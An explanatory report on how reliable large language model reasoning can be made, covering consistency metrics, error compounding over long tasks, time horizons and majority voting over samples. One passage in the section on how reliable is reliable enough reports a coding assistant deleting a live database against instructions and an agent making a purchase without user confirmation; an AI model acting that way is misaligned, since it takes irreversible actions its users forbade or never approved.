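# How reliable large language model reasoning can be made, and whether newer models are more consistent

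## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to be reliable?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. By doing this, large models can answer exam questions, write software and work through mathematics. Their reasoning is reliable if it is right every time. This is a stricter standard than being right on average, because the same model can solve a problem once and fail it on the next try. How rare such failures can become depends partly on engineering and partly on what "reliable" means, since the word covers several properties that a model can have separately.

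### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a model instead of writing its rules by hand. They pass large amounts of text through a network of simple computing units and adjust the strength of the connections whenever the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes this process at length. The trained model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software usually draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result, so a 500-token answer takes 500 draws.

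One question can get several answers mainly because the model samples its tokens from a probability distribution. Suppose a model, asked for 17 × 24, assigns 97 per cent probability to the tokens that spell 408 and spreads the other 3 per cent over wrong numbers. About three runs in a hundred will then give a wrong answer, although neither the model nor the question has changed.

Many current models write a chain of reasoning, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. The model computes each step from the text so far, so a token drawn at random early on affects everything after it. For example, one run may factorise an expression that another expands, or drop a minus sign that another keeps. A user can set the software to always take the most likely token instead of drawing one at random. Answers then vary much less but are not necessarily right more often, because if the most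 likely tokens lead to a mistake, every run repeats it.

An agent is a model connected by software to tools such as a web browser or a company's database. The software carries out the actions that the model writes and feeds back the results until the job ends. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measured how sampling alone affects an agent's consistency. It used simulated customer-service jobs, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging a pet bed, and graded the agent mainly by comparing the shop's final database with the one correct outcome. Attempts at the same job differed only in the random sampling of messages from the agent and from a second model that played the customer. GPT-4o, among the best models of the time, finished about 61 per cent of the shop jobs on a single attempt, but the chance that it would finish a job in all of eight attempts was only about 25 per cent.

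### The measures

A model's *success rate*, often labelled pass@1, is the share of single attempts that are correct, on one task or over a set of tasks. Most published benchmark scores are success rates.

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct. It suits code generation, where a programmer can test every candidate program and keep one that works. *Pass^k* is the chance that all k attempts are correct. Yao and colleagues proposed it for work like customer service, where every customer needs a correct outcome and nobody filters out bad attempts. Both measures equal the success rate at k = 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

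To estimate them, a tester runs a task n times, counts c correct attempts, and asks what a random selection of k of those attempts would look like. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n, the formulas are:

- pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If a model gets five of six attempts right, its success rate is 83 per cent. Any four of the six include at least one correct attempt, so the estimate of pass@4 is 100 per cent. Only 5 of the 15 possible selections of four avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33 per cent. Raising the success rate to the fourth power would instead give 48 per cent, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average when there are few attempts. Both formulas assume that the attempts are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this requires earlier attempts to leave the outside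 world unchanged for later ones. Testers can reset a simulated airline between attempts, but they can't reset a real airline that has just cancelled the wrong ticket.

If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance p of success, pass^k would equal p^k. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) explains that when the chance of success varies, the average of p^k is at least as large as the average p, raised to the power k. A large gap between the two is therefore a sign that the attempts do not all succeed independently with the same probability. On the shop jobs, a uniform 61 per cent chance of success would have given GPT-4o a pass^8 of about 2 per cent. Yao and colleagues measured 25 per cent, so the model must have finished some jobs nearly every time and others rarely.

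*Outcome consistency* is the extent to which repeated attempts at a task have the same result, whether right or wrong. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compute it as (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate on a task, and average the result over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed, and 0.36 if four in five succeed. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, an earlier version of the formula had a statistical error, since corrected, that gave zero to every task with mixed results.

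Researchers disagree about which of these properties to call reliability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines it as reproducible success, counting a task as consistently solved only if every run succeeds. Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from capability altogether, so a weak system can be highly reliable within its limits. Engineering practice supports this separation, since operators can plan around a machine that always fails in the same place. But a model that is wrong every time gets a perfect score for outcome consistency. This makes pass^k the better measure of whether wrong answers can become rare, though outcome consistency helps explain why pass^k is high or low.

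*Robustness to rewording* is whether a model stays correct when a question is rephrased, or varied without being made harder. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" should lead to the same action. Rabanser and colleagues divide the success rate on paraphrased instructions by the success rate on the originals and cap the result at 1, so a fall from 80 to 72 per cent scores 0.9. Because the ratio compares totals, it misses changes that cancel out, such as when rewording makes the model fail ten tasks it had passed and pass ten it had failed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. It groups four versions of a question and requires four correct runs on each, for sixteen correct answers in all.

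*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be correct. To measure calibration, testers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time and gives every answer 95 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify which answers are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

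A model *abstains* when it declines to answer, or passes the question to a person, instead of giving an answer that may be wrong. Abstention is useful when the model has good discrimination, because low confidence then identifies the likely mistakes and the model can withhold them while losing only a few good answers. Without discrimination, the model withholds the same share of right answers as wrong ones.

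### Two models with the same success rate

Two imaginary models attempt the same 100 tasks. Model A has a 95 per cent chance of solving each task, independently on every attempt. Model B always solves the same 95 tasks and always fails the other five. A averages 95 correct answers per run, give or take a few by chance, and B gets exactly 95. Their average success rates are equal, but A's errors can fall on different tasks each time, while B's are always on the same five.

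| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 95% |
| Pass@5 | 99.99997% | 95% |
| Pass^5 | 77% | 95% |
| Pass^20 | 36% | 95% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.81 | 1 |

The pass^5 of Model A is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. A customer who sends it the same kind of request every week would see a mistake within five weeks nearly one time in four. Most of Model B's customers would never see a mistake, but a few would see one every time. A second run through the tasks would reveal this difference, because A would give one right and one wrong answer on nine or ten of the 100 tasks, and B would do so on none.

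Whether Model A or Model B is better depends on what its owner can do about the failures. Model B is better if someone can identify in advance the five tasks it fails and send them elsewhere. Model A has no such tasks to identify, but a second attempt can correct its mistakes if they are detected.

### What "arbitrarily high" would mean

Reliability can be arbitrarily high on a stated class of tasks if, for any failure rate above zero, some procedure using finite resources fails less often than that. A "procedure" here is everything that turns a question into a final answer: the model, the number of attempts, and whatever chooses among the attempts or checks them. The procedure may change with the target rate, and none has to eliminate failures entirely. For example, keeping failures below one in a million may take a different procedure, using far more resources, than keeping them below one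 in a thousand.

A guarantee of reliability depends heavily on the class of tasks it covers. "Multiply two ten-digit numbers" is a class with a definite boundary and a definite right answer for each task. "Answer whatever a customer may ask" has neither, so a guarantee about it would be hard even to write down. A guarantee must also specify whether its limit on the failure rate applies to each task or to the average across the class. A model that fails 5 per cent of the time on average may still fail every time on five particular tasks, and the low average doesn't help someone who needs one of those five.

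Requiring the cost to be finite is also a weak condition, because a finite cost can still be absurdly high. In practice, the important factor is how fast the cost grows as the permitted failure rate shrinks.

The answer then depends on what the procedure may include. Suppose it can sample repeatedly and has a perfect checker, which accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one. Model A then fails only if all its attempts fail, and the chance of that is 5 per cent after one attempt, 0.25 per cent after two, and less than one in a billion after seven. Each further attempt cuts the failure rate twentyfold, so under these conditions Model A can be made arbitrarily reliable with relatively few attempts. Model B still has a 5 per cent failure rate with the same checker, however many attempts it makes. Pass@k measures this potential for improvement but pass^k does not, so Model A has the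 worse pass^5 even though it is the model that repeated sampling can improve.

Without a checker, some other rule has to choose among the model's answers. Only the first attempt counts when the model can't try again, as with an agent whose first action is to refund the wrong customer.

When a model can decline to answer, a claim about its reliability needs two numbers, the error rate among the answers given and the share of questions answered. If only wrong answers count as failures, a model that declines every question has a failure rate of zero but is useless. If Model B could detect the five tasks it fails, it could decline them and reach a zero error rate while still answering 95 per cent of the questions. Model A could gain from abstention only if something in the individual run, such as an inconsistency between two steps, revealed the error.

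Giving a model tools changes where it fails. A model that uses a calculator makes no multiplication errors, but it can still multiply the wrong numbers. Kelly and colleagues barred search and code execution from their test to measure the models alone. A company using a model has no reason to accept that restriction, so its system may perform better than the model alone.

When a person checks a model's answers, the reliability measured is that of the model and the reviewer together. A reviewer who catches nine mistakes in ten, and never spoils a right answer, cuts a failure rate of 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This takes the reviewer's time on every answer, and the improvement lasts only as long as the reviewer stays attentive. Someone who asks whether a model can be made as reliable as one likes may mean any of these arrangements, and the answer may differ between them.

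### How reliable is reliable enough?

How reliable a model needs to be depends on whether a person checks its output. A person who reads an assistant's draft can correct it before it does any harm, but an unattended system's mistakes take effect. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day and gets 99 per cent of them right still produces 100 wrong outcomes a day. Rabanser and colleagues describe real cases in which a coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise notes that autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure causes harm.

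In *New Paper*, their plain-language account of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan ask for "3-5 nines" in high-stakes work without supervision, meaning a success rate between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent. They also expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before, so going from 99 to 99.9 per cent would take as much work as going from 90 to 99. This is a hunch, not a measurement. If it were right, any level of reliability would be possible in principle, but each extra nine would take the same amount of work again.

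The most famous reliability standard comes from aviation. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to makers of large aeroplanes, sets a limit of about one per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition. A condition is catastrophic if it would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft. The standard is usually quoted as one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which leaves out that the limit applies to each condition separately. The number goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that the design of the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, which gave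 one per billion hours for each.

The FAA adds that the figure is not a goal for accident rates, and that calculating that a design meets it is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however improbable it is. Designers must therefore combine safeguards and check that one cause cannot disable several of them at once.

A failure rate per hour of flight can be converted into a rate per decision, although most wrong answers kill nobody. A system that made 1,000 safety-critical decisions an hour would have to keep the chance of a catastrophic mistake near one in a trillion per decision to stay within one such mistake per billion hours.

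Human performance is a much lower standard. METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete, mentions research suggesting that people fail between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100 trivial tasks. METR used the lower rate to cap models' predicted success at 99.5 per cent in one of its statistical exercises, but warned that the choice "was not carefully considered", so the range is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Even so, it puts human reliability well below 99.9 per cent. Someone who fails 1 in 200 trivial tasks, independently each time, would complete 100 of them without a mistake only about 61 per cent of the time.

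People do worse on tasks that take a little thought. Kelly and colleagues gave volunteers or staff puzzles to solve with pen and paper, most of which took about a minute. Individual raters were right 90.8 per cent of the time on the questions in the final test. That figure somewhat overstates their accuracy, because the researchers had already removed every question that fewer than three of the four raters solved.

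## How quickly do small errors add up in long reasoning?

A long chain of reasoning can be likely to contain a mistake even when each step is almost certainly right. The same is true of a person working through a hundred trivial tasks. How fast reliability falls with length depends on the error rate of each step and on what happens after an error.

### The compounding formula

The *step error rate*, e, is the chance that a step is wrong given that all the earlier steps were right. Multiplying 1 − e across the steps gives the chance that the whole chain has no errors. If e is the same at every step and one error ruins the answer, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − e)^n. With a step error rate of 1 per cent, a 10-step chain succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, a 100-step chain about 37 per cent, and a 1,000-step chain about 4 times in 100,000.

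The formula also gives the maximum error rate per step for a target success rate. For a success rate of s over n steps, the maximum is 1 − s^(1/n), which is close to −ln(s)/n when errors are rare. For 90 per cent success, −ln(0.9) is about 0.105, so the maximum is about one error in 950 steps for a 100-step task and about one in ten million for a million-step task.

At a fixed error rate per step, a model's chance of finishing a chain of reasoning without error falls exponentially as the chain gets longer. Halving the error rate about doubles the length a model can manage at a given success rate. The table shows the longest chain a model can finish without error at or above the stated success rate.

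| Step error rate | 50% success | 90% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6 steps | 1 step | none |
| 1 in 100 | 68 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 1 in 1,000 | 692 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,931 steps | 1,053 steps | 100 steps |

### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in a Harvard lecture that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". He pictured all possible texts as a tree that branches at every token, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each token has some probability e of leaving the smaller tree, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e were 1 per cent, a 500-token answer would be right less than once in a hundred attempts. LeCun called this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He made the same claim in a September 2025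 talk, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The formula alone does not show that e is large. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on sets of 24 separate arithmetic expressions. The model wrote about 1,300 tokens per set and got all 24 right in 99.9 per cent of runs. If every token carried the same risk of causing a wrong answer, that risk was only about one in a million.

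Critics also dispute the assumption that errors are independent. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption. Suppose nine runs in ten contain no errors, and in the tenth the model misreads the question and gets each step wrong 10 per cent of the time. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, but about 90 per cent of 100-step runs succeed, compared with 37 per cent if errors were independent. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, therefore treat the formula as an "intuition pump". They add that a cascade of errors can push success below the formula's prediction, but a cascade only adds mistakes to an answer that is already wrong. Success falls below the prediction if the chance of a *first* mistake is higher in long tasks than in the short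 ones used to estimate it.

A model can also notice and correct a wrong answer it has written, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer, as a commenter points out on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. To include recovery in the formula, suppose a model goes off track with probability e at each step and, once off track, recovers with probability r at each later step. On a long task, the chance that it is on track at the end settles at r/(e + r). With e at 1 per cent and r at 20 per cent, this is about 95 per cent, whether the task has 100 steps or a million.

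That result requires every mistake to be repairable, but an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't recover it. If one mistake in ten is permanent and the model repairs all the others, the original formula applies again with a tenth of the error rate. The chance of success over 100 steps is then 90 per cent instead of 37 per cent, but it still falls towards zero as the number of steps grows. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and treats it as an empirical question whether a model with recoverable errors fits real systems better than (1 − e)^n.

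### Which steps count?

Another objection is that most tokens carry almost no risk. For example, the word "is" is easy to predict after "the capital of France". In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) put the share of "key" tokens, which depend on distant context, at 5 to 10 per cent. They replace the single error rate with one for key tokens (e_key) and one for the rest (e_non), so an n-token answer with k key tokens is correct with probability (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k). If a 1,000-token answer has 50 key tokens, each with a 0.1 per cent error rate, and the rest are never wrong, it is right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent if all 1,000 tokens had that error rate.

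If key tokens were a fixed share of the text, however, the decline would still be exponential, though ten or twenty times slower. The decline stops being exponential only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that this is often the case, but accept that in some tasks, such as long chains of dependent facts, the number of hard decisions grows with the task and reliability remains a problem.

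Their evidence for a slow decline is mixed in quality. On Loong, a test of questions about long documents, GPT-4o's score fell from 81.6 to 32.9 per cent as the input grew from about 10,000 to over 200,000 tokens. A constant risk of error per token would have cut the score to about 2 per cent. But the model was reading those tokens, so the result is weak evidence about errors in what it writes.

They also cite DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that solved more than 10 per cent of arithmetic problems requiring 130 operations. In their view, any reasonable error rate would predict almost no successes at that length, but an error rate of about 1.8 per cent per step predicts a 10 per cent success rate. A result at one length can't refute a formula whose error rate can be adjusted to fit it. Testing whether one rate fits all lengths would require DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at several of them.

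In other results, performance collapses. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59 per cent of the time and four-digit numbers only 4 per cent of the time. Long multiplication takes 9 single-digit products for three-digit numbers and 16 for four-digit numbers, so a constant error rate per product would predict about 39 per cent accuracy for four digits, far above the actual 4 per cent. Arbuzov and colleagues re-examined this and four other results often cited as evidence of exponential decay, and found that in each case accuracy fell with something other than the number of tokens, such as the number of facts to combine. This undermines LeCun's choice of the token as the unit, but is still consistent with errors compounding over hard steps.

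### Half-lives

Another way to measure length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. METR times people on software and reasoning tasks, gives the same tasks to AI agents, and estimates each agent's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same risk of failure for every minute a person would need for the task. When this risk, called the hazard rate, is constant, the chance of success halves each time the task grows by a fixed length, as in radioactive decay.

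If T50 is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T50). Doubling a task therefore squares the success rate: an agent with a 50 per cent chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Setting the chance equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

T_p = T50 × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80 per cent horizon is then about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, the 90 per cent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99 to 99.9 per cent, divides the horizon by ten.

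These predictions roughly matched the data available in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes, and the estimate from the data was 15 minutes. Ord judged that the curve, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted about as well as METR's two-parameter curve, but did not compare them formally.

People's success rate fell more slowly than it would with a constant hazard. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours and more than 20 per cent of those that took 12 hours. With a constant hazard, the success rate at 12 hours would be 0.4 per cent, since that is eight half-lives. People may be better at repairing mistakes, but Ord also noted that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same effect.

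In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible Weibull curve to METR's data. Under this curve, the success rate on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k determines how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every model, with values clustered around 0.6. His estimate for people was about 0.37.

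A lower k raises the success rate on tasks longer than the 50 per cent horizon but lowers it on shorter tasks, and anyone who needs high reliability is limited to those shorter tasks. The table applies both curves to a hypothetical agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours.

| Success rate | Horizon with constant hazard | Horizon with Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
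| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The data do not show which curve is right. METR tested several curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The Weibull curve and METR's usual logistic curve were about equally accurate, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best. Yet Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99 per cent horizon one twentieth of the logistic estimate, and concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

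It is also unclear whether an agent's hazard, its risk of failing in the next moment, falls during a task. If half of all tasks had a half-life of ten minutes and the other half a half-life of ten hours, with a constant hazard in each, about 53 per cent of attempts at one-hour tasks would fail. The success rate at two hours would be only 8 per cent lower in relative terms than at one hour, because nearly all the successes would come from the easier kind of task. The average hazard would fall sharply even though the hazard within each task stayed constant. Zhao proved that, with a suitable mix of easy and hard tasks, a rising hazard can produce any curve of the kind METR fits. A constant hazard can too, unless the curve is too steep. Measuring the curve more precisely therefore cannot show that the hazard falls.

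Repeated runs give more information because they show how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks. Zhao used them to reanalyse METR's data and found no sign of a falling hazard. The results pointed to a rising hazard for some of the strongest models, but in the newer of two data releases this disappeared when Zhao kept only tasks that people had actually timed. The reanalysis assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short task. To test this, researchers need tasks whose individual steps they can check.

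### Does each step get harder as the task gets longer?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one or more of these words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure was in execution.

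With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns than smaller ones, even though the small ones could do a single step correctly.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which could have been because the text was getting longer or because it contained the models' own mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect when the history had no errors, but they made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*.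 It may happen because models are trained to continue text plausibly, and more mistakes are a plausible continuation of a history full of them.

Larger models still showed self-conditioning, and asking models to check their own answers did not fully prevent it. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely text. Another possible reason is that the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they approached each turn afresh. Removing earlier turns also helped models that did not reason before answering.

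Sinha and colleagues then tested how many words a model could add up in a single turn and be right at least 80 per cent of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the compounding formula, these lengths imply a step accuracy of about 99.99 per cent for GPT-5 and 99.81 per cent for Gemini. The two would look equally good on a short test, but this gap of less than 0.2 percentage points produces an eighteenfold difference in length. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that progress looks negligible on single steps when it can greatly extend the tasks a model can finish. Addition is an easy test, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order, while many real tasks require it to finish one step before starting the next.

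Zhao used a stricter chain to check whether early steps are equally hard in short and long tasks. The model started from a given number and repeatedly multiplied by one listed value and added another, so each result depended on the one before. Each 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step problem. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 87 per cent of runs when they were the whole task, but in 72 per cent when 24 more followed. If each half of the longer task had been as reliable as the 24-step task alone, about 76 per cent of runs would have got all 48 steps right, but Zhao's figures imply that no more than about 22 per cent did.

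Three more experiments showed the same effect, including one on gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the question, although these added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct halfway value and set the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. Splitting long work into shorter tasks can therefore keep the error rate per step low, if something can verify the intermediate result.

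Both models were trained to reason before answering. That kind of training removed self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' test, but these two models still did worse as length increased. They are small and the task is artificial, so the effect may be a different size in the strongest models.

### Tests on models of late 2026

*The Horizon Gap* (August 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concluded that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer. Researchers have to measure the decline for each kind of task.

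Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, built 105 tasks in which an agent types commands to configure and repair real software. Most tasks have six segments, each building on the last, and a run ends at the first segment the agent fails. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88 per cent of the segments it reached, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker open model, passed 74 per cent. Over six segments, this modest gap grew to a nearly threefold difference in finished tasks, 47 per cent against 16 per cent.

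These figures do not show whether the risk is constant, because Huang and colleagues used the geometric mean of the six pass rates. The sixth power of that mean always equals the share of runs that pass all six segments, however the individual rates vary. A segment also counts as passed if the agent makes a mistake but corrects it before the segment ends, so errors still compounded substantially despite these corrections.

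The same study supports the view that only some steps count. Huang and colleagues define a task's *depth* as the number of turns that must happen in sequence because the agent has to read one result before choosing its next command. They estimated depth by finding the lowest turn limit at which a model still passed. On two existing benchmarks, deeper tasks had lower pass rates even after the researchers accounted for the amount of work involved. Once they knew a task's depth, the number of turns an agent took without a limit gave them no further information about its difficulty.

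Even the strongest models still do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code that simulates a three-dimensional scene as a sequence of events. On one group of tasks, Fable 5.1, working through the Claude Code software, and GPT-6 Astra both scored about a fifth as much on 13-step sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less when it worked through another program, Codex CLI, so how quickly errors build up depends on the software around a model as well as on the model.

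## Can repeated sampling and voting make reliability as high as one likes?

The software around a model can sample the same step several times and keep the most common answer. This kind of voting can make failures as rare as one likes, even over a very long chain of steps, if the correct answer is the most likely one at every step. But at any step where a wrong answer is the most likely, more votes make the error more certain. The limits of voting depend on how often a wrong answer is the most likely one, and on whether different models tend to give the same wrong answer.

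### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann studied how a machine could work reliably when its components sometimes fail. His paper *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956) describes a component with three inputs that outputs whichever value most of them carry. This component takes a vote among several copies of a circuit that compute the same value.

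Suppose each of the three inputs is wrong with probability h, independently of the others. At least two are then wrong with probability 3h² − 2h³, which is less than h as long as h is below one half. The voting component can also malfunction, with probability f, and reverse its output. The overall probability of a wrong output is then f + (1 − 2f)(3h² − 2h³). If f is 1 per cent and the machine repeats the vote in successive stages, the error rate settles at about 1.03 per cent, however many stages there are. If f is above one in six, errors build up until the output is as likely to be wrong as right.

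A single output can't have an error rate below f, because the last component may fail. Von Neumann avoided this limit by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires and taking the majority value. If the components are reliable enough, the chance that most of the wires are wrong falls towards zero as the bundle grows.

Voting over a model's answers is simpler in one way, because ordinary software counts the votes almost without error. But von Neumann assumed that components fail independently and at random, while a model may give the same wrong answer nearly every time.

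### The amplification theorem

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, proved a comparable result for language models. A model carries out a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before, and one uncorrected error ruins the result. At every step the software draws m independent answers and keeps the most common. The theorem uses four other quantities:

- n is the number of steps.
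- g is the *margin*, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the likeliest wrong answer. Every step must have a margin of at least g, provided that the steps before it were right.
- A is the largest number of different wrong answers that the model might give at any one step.
- d is the highest acceptable chance that the whole chain fails.

With ln for the natural logarithm, the chain fails with probability at most d if

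m ≥ (2/g²) × ln(A × n/d)

The proof takes three steps.

1. Compare the correct answer with one particular wrong answer. Score each sample +1 if it is the correct answer, −1 if it is that wrong answer, and 0 if it is anything else. The expected score is at least g, and the wrong answer can tie or win only if the average score of the m samples is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to stray from its expected value, puts the chance of this at exp(−mg²/2) or less.
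2. There are at most A wrong answers, so the chance that any of them ties or wins is at most A × exp(−mg²/2).
3. With m as large as the theorem requires, that chance is at most d/n. Adding it up over n steps gives at most d.

For example, suppose that at every step a model gives the correct answer 60 per cent of the time and the most likely wrong answer 30 per cent of the time, with at most ten different wrong answers possible. Without voting, it would practically never finish 1,000 steps correctly. With voting, the theorem guarantees a 99 per cent chance of success if the model is sampled 307 times per step. For a million steps, the number rises to 461. Cutting the permitted failure rate tenfold adds about 51 samples per step. The proof is conservative, so fewer samples would often be enough.

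Voting therefore meets the definition of arbitrarily high reliability, and the number of samples it needs grows slowly as the permitted failure rate shrinks. That number depends far more on the margin than on the length of the chain. If the margin in the example were 3 percentage points instead of 30, each of the 1,000 steps would need about 30,700 samples. The correct answer only needs more votes than any single wrong answer, so 30 per cent is enough if no wrong answer exceeds 20 per cent.

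In general, no other way of combining the samples can do much better. Zhao and colleagues showed this with an imaginary maze in which every junction has two exits. The model picks the right exit slightly more often than the wrong one, and a wrong turn leads to junctions that look just like the others, so nothing later reveals the mistake. Any method that samples only at the current junction, gets no sign of whether a choice was right and can't turn back needs at least (n/4g²) × ln(n/8d) samples on average, which grows in the same way as the number in the theorem.

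The value of g has to be the smallest margin anywhere in the chain, not the average. When Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic with large numbers, it got about 4.9 per cent of steps wrong. The rate of wrong samples varied sharply between points in a chain, so a single error rate did not describe the data.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to get a small model through more than a million dependent steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that wrote out the whole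 solution usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

The researchers used a separate model call for each move. Each call received the solution method, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier history, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. Software passed the winning answer to the next call. In preliminary tests, the error rate per step stayed about the same as the number of disks rose.

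For each move, the software collected answers until one had k more votes than any other. It therefore stopped after k votes if all the answers agreed, and collected more if they didn't.

To work out how reliable this rule is, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that ends with the correct answer k ahead has a mirror image in which right and wrong votes trade places and the wrong answer wins. The mirror image has k more wrong votes and k fewer right ones, so it is ((1 − p)/p)^k times as likely. These are the odds of a wrong decision, and the chance of getting all s steps right is

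(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

If p is 99 per cent, the chance of a wrong decision is about one in a million with k = 3 and one in 100 million with k = 4. The chance that a million steps all succeed is about 36 per cent with k = 3 and 99 per cent with k = 4. A step takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, so raising k from 3 to 4 adds about one vote per step. As in the amplification theorem, the number of votes per step has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

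Voting on longer stretches of the task would be far more expensive, because two answers match only if all their moves match. By the researchers' formula, voting on stretches of 1,000 moves would cost about 23,000 times as much as voting on single moves, assuming 99 per cent accuracy per step and the same k.

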